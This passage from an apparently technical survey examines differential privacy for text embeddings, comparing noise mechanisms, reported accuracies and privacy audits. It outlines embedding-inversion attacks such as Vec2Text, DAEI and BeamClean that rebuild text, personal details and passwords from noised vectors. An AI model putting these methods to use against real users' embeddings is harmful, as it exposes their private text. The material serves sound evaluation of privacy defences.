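The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero. In the last term, the variances of the independent entries add up to σ²w₁² + σ²w₂² + …, which is σ²‖w‖². So

E[(w·(x + z) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

With many records, training on noisy vectors therefore has the same effect as training on clean ones with a penalty on large weights, equal to the noise variance times the squared length of w. This is ridge regression, which statisticians often use because the penalty stops a model from fitting chance patterns in the data, so a little noise can improve accuracy.

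The noise needed for a small epsilon is not little. In the 768-number Gaussian example at epsilon 1, σ² is about 56, while the average squared entry of a length-1 embedding is 0.0013. The penalty then dominates, and the best weights are approximately

w ≈ b / σ²

where b is the average of y · x over all records. If the two classes are equally common and have the labels +1 and −1, b is half the difference between the average embeddings of the two classes. Heavy noise thus reduces the model to asking which class average a text is closer to. The weights are tiny, but that doesn't affect whether a prediction is positive or negative.

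So a server can still learn a good classifier if it has enough users to estimate the class averages, but that classifier will do poorly on noisy vectors. At this noise level, no classifier can tell even two exactly opposite embeddings apart more than about 55% of the time. The user's device could instead download the classifier and apply it to the clean embedding, but Du and colleagues decided against this because it would reveal the company's model and give users more work.

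### Averaging over many people

Averaging embeddings from N people shrinks independent noise by a factor of about √N. In the Gaussian example, each person's noise has a length of 207, so the noise in the average has a length of about 207/√N. Reducing it to 0.1, a tenth of the length of one embedding, takes (207/0.1)², or about 4.3 million people. The table gives the same calculation for the other mechanisms.

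| Who adds the noise, and how | People needed at epsilon 1 | People needed at epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each user, Laplace | 470 million | 4.7 million |
| Each user, Gaussian (delta 0.00001) | 4.3 million | 78,000 |
| Each user, PrivUnit | 490,000 | 8,000 |
| A trusted curator, Gaussian noise on the total (delta 0.00001) | 2,100 | 280 |

A classifier needs fewer people. When it scores a clean text against a noisy average, only the noise along that text's direction affects the score. With Gaussian noise at epsilon 1, averaging over 5,600 people reduces the standard deviation of that noise to 0.1. If users also randomise a binary label at epsilon 1, the server needs about 4.7 times as many people, the same factor as in a randomised-response survey.

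In the last row of the table, one draw of noise covers the whole group, so dividing the total by the number of people also divides the noise. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* gets this benefit without a trusted curator. It avoids adding full local noise to each embedding because that would distort the results too much. The method first groups similar texts and drops the groups that are too small. Each remaining user adds a small part of the required noise and splits the noisy vector into two shares, one for each of two servers. Neither share reveals anything alone, and the servers add up their shares across the whole group before combining the totals. A language model then turns each group's noisy average into synthetic text.

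The guarantee is (ε, δ)-differential privacy for one text, with a delta of one in a million. It isn't local, because two servers that colluded could rebuild each person's vector with only a fraction of the noise. The researchers tested the method by predicting the one-to-five star ratings of Yelp reviews. Accuracy is 0.20 for guessing and 0.63 for a model trained on the real reviews. The method's accuracy was 0.30 to 0.35 at epsilon 4, depending on how they used the output, 0.42 to 0.46 at epsilon 8, and 0.46 to 0.48 at epsilon 16. Without noise it was only 0.47 to 0.51, so at the larger epsilons most of the loss came from replacing the reviews with group averages. People with unusual texts contribute nothing to the result because their groups are too small, which the researchers count as extra protection.

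### Shrinking the embedding

Another way to reduce the noise is to shorten the embedding first. In *Private Release of Text Embedding Vectors*, Feyisetan and Kasiviswanathan (2021) multiply each vector by a public random matrix that reduces it from d numbers to m. The matrix roughly preserves the distances between vectors, but it may stretch some of them by a factor of up to 1 + β, for a β that the designer chooses, so the device scales the noise up by that factor. Delta covers the small chance that the matrix stretches some distance further. Each vector gets metric privacy with a small delta, and the noise grows with m instead of d.

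The size of m depends on how varied the possible inputs are. For a finite list of vectors, m grows with the logarithm of the list's length, divided by β². That logarithm is only about 13 for the 400,000 words in GloVe, but about 258 for all possible 20-word strings over the same vocabulary. With β at 0.5, the formula gives roughly 1,000 dimensions for these strings, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. So for whole sentences, the theorem may not guarantee any reduction from 768 dimensions.

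Du and colleagues train their linear maps instead of drawing them at random. Their privacy unit is a whole sentence, and their epsilon is a metric epsilon, per unit of distance between the shrunken embeddings. The table shows their results on SST-2, film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, at a metric epsilon of 10 per epoch with normalised planar Laplace noise. The ceiling in the last column is calculated here from the noise formula. It is the accuracy the best possible classifier would reach if training had pushed the two classes to exactly opposite points of the sphere.

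| Numbers in the embedding | Reported accuracy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92% | 99% |
| 32 | 88% | 96% |
| 64 | 83% | 89% |
| 128 | 76% | 81% |
| 256 | 68% | 73% |
| 512 | 63% | 67% |
| 768 | 55% | 64% |

Without noise, accuracy was 92% to 93% at every size, so the reduction did not lower accuracy on this task. With noise, the results stay below the ceiling and follow it closely, so they are consistent with the stated noise, unlike one of DPNR's results. The researchers chose 16 numbers because that size gave the best accuracy on the test data. Choosing this way usually inflates the reported accuracy, but the gap between 16 and 32 is too large for that to explain. The Purkayastha mechanism also reached 92% at 16 numbers, and the other two tasks, longer film reviews (IMDb) and question answering (QNLI), showed the same pattern. The researchers warn that using fewer than 10 numbers noticeably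 hurt performance on some harder tasks.

Du and colleagues also compare their method with DP-SGD, citing an average accuracy of 68.5% over four tasks at a central epsilon of 6.7 per training example, against 91.8% without privacy. The comparison isn't fair. The 68.5% comes from a 2022 paper by Da Yu and co-workers, which, as Du and colleagues note, also presents a version of DP-SGD that trains only a few added weights and loses little accuracy. The epsilons also measure different things. The DP-SGD epsilon limits what the finished model reveals about a training example, while the epsilon in Du and colleagues' method is a rate per unit of distance, which converts to a plain epsilon of 60 after three epochs.

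### Protecting one sentence of a document

Meehan, Mrini and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Sentence-level Privacy for Document Embeddings*, protect a smaller unit. Their method, DeepCandidate, gives pure LDP for any single sentence in a document. As with words, the epsilons add up, so a ten-sentence review at epsilon 10 per sentence has a total bound of 100.

DeepCandidate never releases a noisy version of the user's own embedding. It picks one of 5,000 embeddings of public documents:

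1. The device embeds each sentence of the private document separately.
2. It computes how central each public candidate is among these sentence vectors. The measure is Tukey depth. Cut the space with a plane through the candidate and count the sentence vectors on the smaller side. The depth is the lowest count that any such plane gives.
3. It picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε · depth / 2).

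Replacing one sentence changes any depth by at most 1. That changes a candidate's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the sum of all weights by at most the same factor, so the probability of choosing that candidate changes by a factor of at most e^ε. This bound doesn't depend on the embedding's dimension, so longer embeddings need no extra noise.

The method needs long documents, since a candidate's depth can't exceed half the number of sentences. At epsilon 3, at least 55 of the 5,000 candidates must have a depth of 5 for the device to pick one of them 95% of the time, and a depth of 5 requires at least ten sentences. At epsilon 10, five candidates with a depth of 2 are enough.

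Meehan and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, book reviews and newsgroup posts. From an epsilon of about 25 upward, its scores levelled off 10% to 15% below those without privacy. At epsilon 10, it worked well mainly for documents with more than 10 to 15 sentences. The standard approach of clipping each sentence vector, averaging and adding Laplace noise never did much better than random guessing. Meehan and colleagues trained their classifier on document embeddings without noise and used the private embeddings only for testing. The experiment therefore shows that a trained classifier can work on private embeddings, but not that a server could learn the task from them.

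### Protecting words and tokens

Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy*, compared seven methods that replace words one at a time, including the nearest-word mechanism and TEM. The privacy unit is a single word, and epsilon is mostly a metric epsilon per unit of distance between GloVe vectors. The researchers altered the training and test texts in the same way and trained a small neural network on the altered training set.

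On film reviews, a network using 300-dimensional word vectors classified 84.5% of the original texts correctly, and 81.9% with TEM at epsilon 5. But in the example the paper prints, TEM at epsilon 5 returned every word of the review unchanged. Neighbouring words in GloVe are so far apart that, for an 81-word review (the average length in this test), the bound on privacy loss is over 2,300 even compared with a review that replaces each word by its nearest neighbour.

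At the same setting, the nearest-word mechanism scored 56.8%, and its printed example is a string of unrelated words, including "dubai", "sandal" and "pulitzer". The Gumbel method scored about 81% at epsilons of 1, 5 and 10. It chooses among only a few candidate words, so its output stays close to the original whatever the epsilon. In 17 of the 126 settings, the altered texts gave higher accuracy than the originals. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that word replacement may make models more robust, which would be consistent with noise acting as a penalty.

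*Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2024) protects texts only when a user queries a finished model, so it involves no training on private data. The user's device looks up a vector for each token and adds planar Laplace noise, with a metric epsilon per token. The server runs the rest of the language model on the noisy vectors and returns a single embedding. A smaller model on the user's device then tries to remove the effect of the noise, which it can do better than the server because it has access to the exact noise added.

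On average, accuracy was 4% to 5% lower than without noise, and it hardly changed with epsilon. For the T5 models, it was nearly the same at an epsilon of 0.001 as at 1. This is suspicious because Mai and colleagues themselves estimate that T5's noisy vectors carry almost no information about the text at epsilons of 0.1 and below. Part of the explanation is that some of the tests have one very common answer. For example, about 70% of the sentences in CoLA, a grammar test, are labeled "acceptable", and the T5 models scored 0.69 or 0.70 on it at the lowest epsilon.

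The AUC measure avoids this problem. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Split-and-Denoise scored between 0.54 and 0.69, ahead of its rivals but often not far above guessing. At the lowest epsilons, even these scores may come entirely from processing on the user's device. The small model receives both the noisy token vectors and the noise, and subtracting the noise from the vectors recovers the original text. Its output is therefore not post-processing of a private release, so the privacy guarantee does not cover a denoised embedding that the user forwards to someone else.

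### Letting a network choose the noise

All the methods above fix the noise by a formula. *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (El Zein and Henderson, 2026) trains a network to choose the noise. For each token, a layer on top of BERT outputs an average vector, a noise level for each entry and a weight. The device draws a random sample from these and shares only the sample. Training rewards accuracy on the task and penalises the amount of information the sample carries (the "information bottleneck" in the title), so the network learns to keep what the task needs and blur the rest.

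The unit of privacy is the whole text, and any two texts count as neighbours. On SST-2 the method reached 91.7% accuracy with an epsilon of 10.9 and a delta of 0.00001, compared with 92.9% for ordinary BERT. But this epsilon is for Bayesian differential privacy, which compares a text with others drawn from the same kind of data instead of with every possible text. El Zein and Henderson computed the privacy loss from pairs of texts in the test set. An unusual text could have a larger loss, and no clipping step limits how large. The guarantee also has the encoder gap, since it doesn't cover the texts that trained the network.

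Their other privacy measure, the Rényi divergence, conflicts with their reported accuracy. It measures how different the outputs for two texts are, and is zero when the outputs have the same distribution. On SST-2, the largest value for any pair of test texts is 0.19. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small limits any classifier to about 65% accuracy on two equally common classes, and SST-2's classes are nearly equal in size. Their accuracy of 91.7% would need a divergence of at least 1.4. The simplest method in their comparison, which adds fixed Gaussian noise, has the same problem. Its reported divergence of 2.30 limits accuracy to about 85%, but its reported accuracy is 91.3%. The cause is unknown. The divergences may describe something other than what the classifier received, so they are weak evidence of privacy until someone explains the conflict.

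### What accuracy can show

Accuracy measures how useful the noisy vectors are for one task. It also sets a minimum for the privacy loss, because a classifier can't be right 92% of the time on two equally common classes unless the plain epsilon is at least ln(0.92/0.08), or about 2.4. It doesn't set a maximum, because 92% accuracy requires only about 0.6 bits of information about the label, and the same vector might also carry the author's name, or nothing else. Limiting that other information requires a proof, and showing how much of it someone can extract requires attacks.

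Two-class tasks need little information, so they can tolerate noise that would make a harder task fail. In Du's experiments, training could push positive and negative sentences to opposite ends of the sphere, where even strong noise rarely causes one to be mistaken for the other. The five classes of star ratings are harder to separate, which may be one reason the Yelp test showed larger losses.

The number of classes is a poor guide to how difficult a task is. In Meisenbacher's comparison at epsilon 1, four of the seven methods fell to between 50% and 55% on the two-class film reviews, about the same as guessing. The same four methods scored 46% to 65% on news articles with four topics, where guessing scores 25%. This is probably because words about sport and words about business have vectors that are far apart, and many words in an article point to its topic, so some of the signal remains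 when the noise averages out. "Good" and "bad" have similar vectors, so much less noise is enough to hide the difference between them.

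## Attack experiments: rebuilding text from noised embeddings

Predicting sentiment from a noisy vector tests for only one kind of information the vector might still contain. Embedding inversion is a broader test, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the original text from the vector. Some published experiments report that noise stops these attacks, while others report that no defence works. Most of this disagreement is explained by differences in how much noise the experiments used and which unit they protected.

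### Guess, re-embed, correct

Vec2Text, the attack by Morris and colleagues that came up earlier, works by repeated correction. The attacker must be able to embed texts of their own with the same encoder, but doesn't need to see inside it. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, describe the procedure:

1. The attacker trains a language model on pairs of texts and embeddings. Given the target embedding, the model writes a first guess at the text.
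2. The attacker embeds the guess.
3. A second model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two and the words of the guess. It writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times. A more thorough version keeps several candidate texts at each round.

The table shows the results for 32-token texts embedded with the GTR encoder, next to those from Seputis and colleagues' repeat of the experiment. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many short runs of words the reconstruction shares with the original.

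| Stage of the attack | BLEU, original | BLEU, repeated | Exact matches, original | Exact matches, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.319 | 0.314 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 correction | 0.507 | 0.494 | 0% | 1% |
| 20 corrections | 0.839 | 0.836 | 40% | 58% |
| 50 corrections | 0.854 | 0.846 | 41% | 59% |
| 50 corrections, several candidates | 0.973 | 0.985 | 92% | 94% |

The first guess is never exactly right, so the attack succeeds because of the corrections. Seputis and colleagues used the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released, so their study confirms what those models can do but not that others could reproduce the training.

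The attack's success depends on text length. Against an OpenAI encoder, the original study reported exact recovery of 61% of 32-token texts. The attack model used for that result is not public, and the released one, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 5%. Both studies reported exact recovery of 8% of texts of about 81 tokens. On new kinds of text, both reported a BLEU score of 0.95 for short Quora questions, but the repeat study scored much lower than the original on long biomedical abstracts (0.09 against 0.23).

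Seputis and colleagues also tested their attack on passwords from a 2015 leak. Without having been trained on passwords, the model for OpenAI's encoder recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "mafia4", and 4% of the hard ones.

### Why a little noise stops the standard attack

Seputis and colleagues repeated Morris and colleagues' noise test on five datasets and confirmed that noise of 0.01 per entry stops most of the attack while barely affecting search. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, tested the same noise on ten datasets. BLEU fell from 0.31–0.93 to 0.04–0.09, while a standard search-quality score changed by no more than 0.013 on any dataset.

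The reconstructions still shared many words with the originals. Feng and colleagues measured single-word overlap (ROUGE-1) of 0.36 to 0.44 after noise, compared with 0.69 to 0.98 before noise. Some of that overlap must come from common words such as "the", but they concluded that a relatively large part of the documents remained recoverable.

Vec2Text does badly on noisy vectors partly because its models were trained only on clean ones. Noise also disrupts its corrections. Without noise, the guess's embedding has an average cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the target after 20 rounds. For vectors of length 1, that is a distance of 0.14, and the corrector must use this small difference to fix the last wrong words. But noise of 0.01 per entry has a total length of about 0.28 in 768 dimensions, so even a perfect guess's embedding would be about 0.28 from the noisy target.

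If the embedding service also adds noise to the attacker's queries, the difference between the target embedding and the embedding of the attacker's guess contains noise from both, with a combined length of about 0.39. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Double Noise Trap". The corrector then changes words to match random noise.

The noised embedding still contains the information, however. As calculated earlier, an observer choosing between two known texts whose embeddings are 0.14 apart would be wrong less than once in a trillion tries. The noise hinders an attacker who tries to match the whole vector much more than one who knows which directions to ignore.

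A result from Seputis and colleagues also suggests that the standard attack is fragile. They rounded each number in the embedding to one of 256 levels, which adds no randomness and so has no epsilon. For a vector of length 1, rounding moves each number by at most 0.004, but the BLEU score of the rebuilt text fell from 0.59 to 0.19 on one dataset, with no change in search quality. They warned that an attacker who knew about the rounding could train on rounded vectors or try to undo it.

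### Removing the noise first

Wang and colleagues built DAEI, an attack of this kind against Gaussian noise. The attacker has the noisy embeddings of hidden texts but never sees the clean ones. The attacker knows that the noise is Gaussian and can send texts to the embedding service and get noisy vectors back. From the spread of ten noisy vectors for one text, the attacker can estimate the noise's standard deviation to within about 1%.

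The main new part of the attack is a denoiser, a neural network that moves a noisy vector towards where real text embeddings lie. These embeddings occupy a small part of the 768-dimensional space. By one measure, the local dimension around a clean embedding is about 48. Adding noise raised it to 51, and denoising returned it to about 48.

A denoiser normally learns by comparing its output with the clean vector. This attacker has none, so Wang and colleagues used a formula from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate. For a denoiser h, a noisy vector y with n entries and noise of standard deviation σ, the formula is

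error estimate = ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − nσ²

The term div h(y) adds up how much each output number changes as the matching input number changes. On average, this estimate equals the true squared distance between h(y) and the clean vector, although the clean vector doesn't appear in it. For example, a denoiser that returns its input unchanged has a first term of 0 and a div of n, so the estimate is nσ², the expected squared length of the noise.

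The attack then works much like Vec2Text. A language model learns to write text from denoised vectors, and further training adjusts the denoiser and the language model together. The corrector compares vectors that have both been denoised. Wang and colleagues trained the attack on up to 7 million search queries, web passages and Yahoo Answers questions.

The experiments tested attacks on embeddings from GTR-base and GTE-base, two public encoders with different designs, with noise of 0.01 per entry. The test texts had at most 32 tokens. Token F1 measures the overlap in single tokens between the original and rebuilt texts, regardless of order.

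| Attack | BLEU, GTR | Token F1, GTR | BLEU, GTE | Token F1, GTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Denoiser, then text generation | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| DAEI in full | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Vec2Text with no noise at all | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Training Vec2Text on noisy vectors improved the attack only slightly. DAEI still reached 78% of the noise-free BLEU on GTR and 72% on GTE, even though its denoiser reduced the squared error by only 29% on GTR and 24% on GTE.

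Noise of 0.01 corresponds to an epsilon of about 21,000 for vectors of length 1. The GTR vectors in this experiment seem to have been shorter, with a length of about 0.64. Their average cosine similarity with their noisy versions was 0.918, compared with the 0.964 expected for vectors of length 1. At that length, epsilon would be closer to 9,000, which is still far too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

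Wang and colleagues also tested the GTR attack, trained with noise of 0.01, on vectors with other amounts of noise. BLEU was 0.49 at 0.005, 0.46 at 0.015 and 0.40 at 0.02. Varying the noise a little from one vector to the next would therefore give a service almost no extra protection. Even at 0.02, epsilon is about 5,400 for vectors of length 1.

On kinds of text missing from the training data, the results varied widely.

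| Test texts | BLEU without noise | BLEU with noise, Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | BLEU with noise, DAEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Python coding tasks | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Claims about climate | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| News articles (AG News) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

AG News texts average about 61 tokens, while those in the other datasets average 22 to 30. The attack failed on AG News even without noise, with a BLEU of only 0.10, so the noise does not explain the failure. With noise, DAEI kept 77% of that score, about the same share as on the shorter texts. Long documents have some protection from current inversion attacks, but a better attack on long texts would remove it.

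A determined attacker could probably do more than DAEI shows. GTR and GTE are public, so an attacker could run them and train a denoiser on pairs of clean and noisy vectors. If the encoder is secret, the attacker could embed the same text many times and average the results to get a nearly clean vector. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging works for the attacker's own texts, but they chose the harder setting.

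The noise-free BLEU of 0.63 is also well below Vec2Text's 0.97. Wang and colleagues trained on texts of up to 128 tokens but tested on 32-token texts, and Seputis and colleagues had found that a model trained for 128 tokens does poorly at that length. An attack trained for 32 tokens might recover more.

### Attacking one token at a time

Some systems, such as the one from Mai and colleagues described earlier, send a noisy vector for every token. The usual test is to replace each noisy vector with the nearest token in the encoder's vocabulary and count how many are right. In *BeamClean*, Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025) argue that this test is too weak because it treats each token separately, although the tokens in real text depend on one another.

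The attacker has the noisy vectors and the model's public table of token embeddings, but doesn't know the noise level. The attack works through the text from left to right. At each position, it scores every candidate token by multiplying the probability that noise would have moved that token's embedding to the observed vector by the probability that a language model gives the token after the preceding words. It then keeps the 20 best partial texts and updates its estimate of the noise level before moving to the next position. The experiments used a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B.

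| Noise and stated epsilon per token | What the attacker tried to recover | Nearest token | BeamClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 15 | Tokens of news sentences | 42% | 74% |
| Laplace, 8.5 | Tokens of news sentences | 18% | 86% |
| Laplace, 8.5 | Personal details in user prompts | 1.9% | 60% |
| Laplace, about 9.6 (GPT-2 embeddings) | Tokens of news sentences | 17% | 77% |

An engineer who relied on the nearest-token test would conclude that noise hid 98% of the personal details, when it hid about 40%. Part of BeamClean's large advantage on Laplace noise may come from using the right formula for the noise, because straight-line distance is the best way to compare single tokens under Gaussian noise but not under Laplace noise.

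The guarantee covers only one token, and the language model uses the preceding words to narrow the options for that token. At epsilon 8.5, the odds between two tokens can change by a factor of up to about 4,900. If the preceding words leave only a handful of plausible tokens, a change that large is more than enough to choose among them. For a text of 32 tokens, the epsilons add up to 272.

The stated epsilons may also be too low. Kale and colleagues report neither the sensitivity nor the delta, and their Gaussian formula is valid only for epsilons below 1. In the GPT-2 experiment, a noise scale of 0.6 at epsilon 9.6 implies an L1 sensitivity of about 5.8. If the vectors have 768 numbers, as in the smallest GPT-2, no two tokens could then differ by more than 0.0075 per number on average. Noise of that scale would almost completely hide such small differences if they were spread evenly, yet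 even the nearest-token method was right 17% of the time. The true L1 sensitivity is probably much larger, and so is the true epsilon.

### Attacks that need little or no training data

Vec2Text learns from millions of pairs of texts and embeddings from the target encoder. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) needs 1,000 or fewer. The attacker first trains a text generator on 150,000 public texts, using a public encoder. A few leaked pairs from the target encoder are then enough to calculate a matrix that translates its embeddings into the attacker's own embedding space. The calculation is ordinary least squares and needs no training.

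The results were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 leaked pairs, the score was 0.46 for embeddings from the language model T5 and 0.41 for two OpenAI encoders. Vec2Text scored below 0.20 with the same number of pairs. A single pair gave about 0.10, but random vectors score 0.07, so the claim that one leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack is somewhat overstated.

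Chen and colleagues concluded that none of the defences they tried was effective. This is fair for two of them, shuffling the vector's entries and multiplying the vector by a secret matrix, because both are fixed linear changes that the attacker's own matrix can largely undo. Their results for noise support a different conclusion. The next table shows these results for OpenAI's ada-002 encoder on 200 film-review sentences, with epsilon calculated from Balle and Wang's condition for vectors of length 1 and a delta of 0.00001.

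| Noise per entry | Epsilon | Text recovered (ROUGE-L) | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20 | 92% |
| 0.01 | about 21,000 | 0.18 | 90% |
| 0.05 | about 970 | 0.09 | 82.5% |
| 0.1 | about 284 | 0.08 | 71% |
| 0.5 | about 24 | 0.08 | 51.5% |
| 1 | about 10 | 0.06 | 53.5% |
| Random vectors | – | 0.07 | 56.5% |

Noise of 0.01 did almost nothing against ALGEN. From 0.05 upward, the attacker recovered little more than random vectors would give, and sentiment accuracy fell more slowly than recovery did. But ALGEN does not remove noise, and DAEI's results suggest that an attack that does could recover more at 0.05.

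Chen and colleagues also tested the two mechanisms of Du and colleagues, which give metric privacy for a whole sentence, at metric epsilons of 1, 4, 8 and 12. On a set of short image captions (SNLI), all 40 combinations of encoder, mechanism and epsilon gave a ROUGE-L between 0.11 and 0.13, and random vectors gave 0.12. Chen and colleagues report that the attack kept more than 25% of its undefended score. But random vectors keep about 29% for the T5 encoder, so the attack did no better in this test than it would with no information about the text.

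The accompanying usefulness figures need more caution. At a metric epsilon of 12, the sentiment classifier was right 94.5% of the time on ada-002 embeddings. If the noise had been added to all 1,536 dimensions, no classifier could have exceeded about 62%, even with exactly opposite embeddings for the two classes. The classifier therefore probably used a shortened vector trained for the task, as in Du's own experiments. Such a vector can hold little information about the sentence beyond its sentiment, so the shortening may have stopped the attack as much as the noise did.

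*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* introduces ZSInvert, an attack that searches for a text whose embedding is close to the target and needs no training for a particular encoder. The paper describes the attack as robust to noise. Wang and colleagues tested it on the noisy vectors they used for DAEI. On GTE, its texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the target, compared with 0.86 for DAEI, but BLEU was 0.01 and token F1 only 0.12. Finding a text whose embedding is near the target is much easier than recovering the original words. Such a text might still reveal the topic, which word-overlap scores would mostly miss.

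### An epsilon that is a distance

*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) presents a defence that trains a network to choose the direction of the noise for each embedding. The training rewards noise that keeps the embedding close to the original vector, moves it towards the centre of a group of similar vectors, and fools a classifier that detects personal information. The noise always has the same length, which the paper calls epsilon and describes as a privacy budget.

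This epsilon is a distance, and a larger value means more protection, the opposite of its meaning in differential privacy. It doesn't limit what anyone can infer. A device that moved every vector by 2.5 in one fixed direction would satisfy the same distance limit, and anyone who knew the direction could subtract the shift and recover the embedding exactly.

TextCrafter may still be useful in practice. With a noise radius of 2.5, BLEU under Vec2Text fell to between 0.01 and 0.03 on four datasets, and classifier accuracy was 74.5% to 79%, compared with 86% to 98.5% without protection. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 per entry has about the same length on a 768-dimensional vector and would have an epsilon in the hundreds, but TextCrafter's learned noise has no known epsilon.

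Tang and colleagues tested properly calibrated Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 4 and a delta of 0.00001 for the whole embedding. Vec2Text recovered no text exactly, and its reconstructions had BLEU scores of 0.04 to 0.09. Classification accuracy on the noised embeddings was 52.5% to 63%, which overstates how useful they were. On financial news sentences with three labels, an accuracy of 63% came with an F1 score of 27%, about what a classifier gets by always choosing the most common label.

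### What stops inversion, and at what epsilon

DAEI doesn't contradict any theorem, because noise of 0.01 never came with a meaningful guarantee. Inversion at a small epsilon would contradict one, and a short argument gives the limit. Suppose the hidden text is equally likely to be any of N candidates, and the device uses pure ε-LDP. For each candidate, the chance that the attacker names it when it is the true text is at most e^ε times the chance that the attacker names it when the true text is some fixed other one. Those other chances add up to at most 1 over all the candidates, because the attacker names only one. Averaging over the candidates gives

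chance of exact recovery ≤ e^ε / N

At epsilon 1 with 1,000 candidates, that is 0.27%, however clever the attack. With a delta above zero, the limit rises by delta.

This also explains why inversion can fail at epsilons that are far too large to protect against other attacks. If a text has 32 tokens and an attacker sees ten equally plausible choices for each one, there are 10^32 candidates, so even at epsilon 50 the chance of exact recovery is below one in a billion. The same epsilon offers no protection against an attacker who is choosing between two known texts. An epsilon of 8.5 per token adds up to 272 for the whole text, which is too large for the guarantee to limit the chance of exact recovery.

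The table lists the experiments. "Whole text" means the guarantee covers any change to the text behind the vector. The epsilons for noise of 0.01 to 0.1 assume vectors of length 1.

| Noise | Unit | Epsilon | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.01 per entry | Whole text | about 21,000 | Vec2Text | Mostly held: BLEU 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Gaussian, 0.01 per entry | Whole text | about 21,000 | DAEI | Failed: BLEU 0.49 (GTR), 0.32 (GTE) |
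| Gaussian, 0.02 per entry | Whole text | about 5,400 | DAEI | Failed: BLEU 0.40 (GTR) |
| Gaussian, 0.1 per entry | Whole text | about 284 | ALGEN | Held, but sentiment accuracy fell from 92% to 71% |
| Gaussian on each token | One token | 15 (stated) | BeamClean | Failed: 74% of tokens recovered |
| Laplace on each token | One token | 8.5 (stated) | BeamClean | Failed: 86% of tokens recovered |
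| Du's two mechanisms | Whole sentence, per unit of distance | 1 to 12 | ALGEN | Held: no better than random vectors |
| Gaussian, calibrated | Whole text | 4 | Vec2Text | Held, with little usefulness left |

A successful attack proves that a system leaks at least as much as the attack recovers. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because a later attack may succeed. Morris and colleagues suggested the 0.01 defence in 2023, and Seputis and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that it worked against Vec2Text, but DAEI overcame it in 2026 with the noise unchanged.

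The same caution applies to every row marked "held", although the reasons for confidence differ. At epsilon 4 for a whole text, the guarantee limits every future attack. A metric epsilon of 12 with straight-line distance gives a plain epsilon of 24, which still limits exact recovery of an unpredictable sentence but does little to stop an attacker from telling which of two candidate sentences was embedded. The choice of attack also matters, since in SPARSE's tests Vec2Text recovered 22% of the listed sensitive words under spherical noise at a metric epsilon of 10.

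## Audits: measured privacy loss against stated epsilon

Epsilon limits how well an observer can tell two known inputs apart, which is easier than rebuilding a text from its embedding. An audit directly tests how well an observer can distinguish the two inputs and produces an empirical epsilon on the same scale as the stated (or nominal) epsilon.

### From a success rate to an epsilon

An audit with two candidates has four steps:

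1. The auditor picks two inputs, x and x′, and tosses a fair coin to choose one.
2. The mechanism randomises the chosen input and releases one output.
3. An observer who knows both inputs sees the output and names one of them.
4. The auditor repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise and records p, the share of correct answers.

Write S for the set of outputs that lead the observer to answer x. Pure LDP then gives two inequalities:

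Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Pr[M(x′) ∉ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x) ∉ S]

The left sides are the chances of a right answer for each input, and the right sides contain the chances of a wrong one. Adding the two lines and halving gives p ≤ e^ε · (1 − p), so

ε ≥ ln( p / (1 − p) )

If the mechanism has a delta, p − δ replaces p in the numerator. With k equally likely candidates, the fraction is multiplied by k − 1, because a random guess is right only one time in k.

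The observed share of correct guesses can be high by chance, so auditors use the lower end of a confidence interval. Suppose the observer guesses correctly 7,400 times in 10,000. At 99% confidence, the true rate is at least 72.8%, so epsilon is at least 0.99. This result would refute a stated epsilon of 0.5 but would be compatible with a stated epsilon of 1 or 1,000.

The number of trials also limits how large an epsilon an audit can measure. If the observer is right in all 10,000 trials, the true success rate could be as low as 0.005^(1/10,000), or 99.947%, since a mechanism with that rate would produce a perfect run one time in 200. Putting 99.947% into the formula gives an epsilon of 7.54. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so measuring an epsilon of 20 would take about 2.6 billion trials. A measured value of 7.5 after 10,000 trials is therefore only a lower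 bound, and the true epsilon could be 8 or 20,000.

Even the best observer's success rate can give an estimate far below the true epsilon. In the earlier Gaussian example at epsilon 1, the best possible guess between two opposite embeddings is right 55% of the time, which gives an estimated epsilon of 0.21 under the formula. The rest of the loss comes from outputs that strongly favour one input but are too rare to have much effect on the average success rate.

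### Audits of survey protocols

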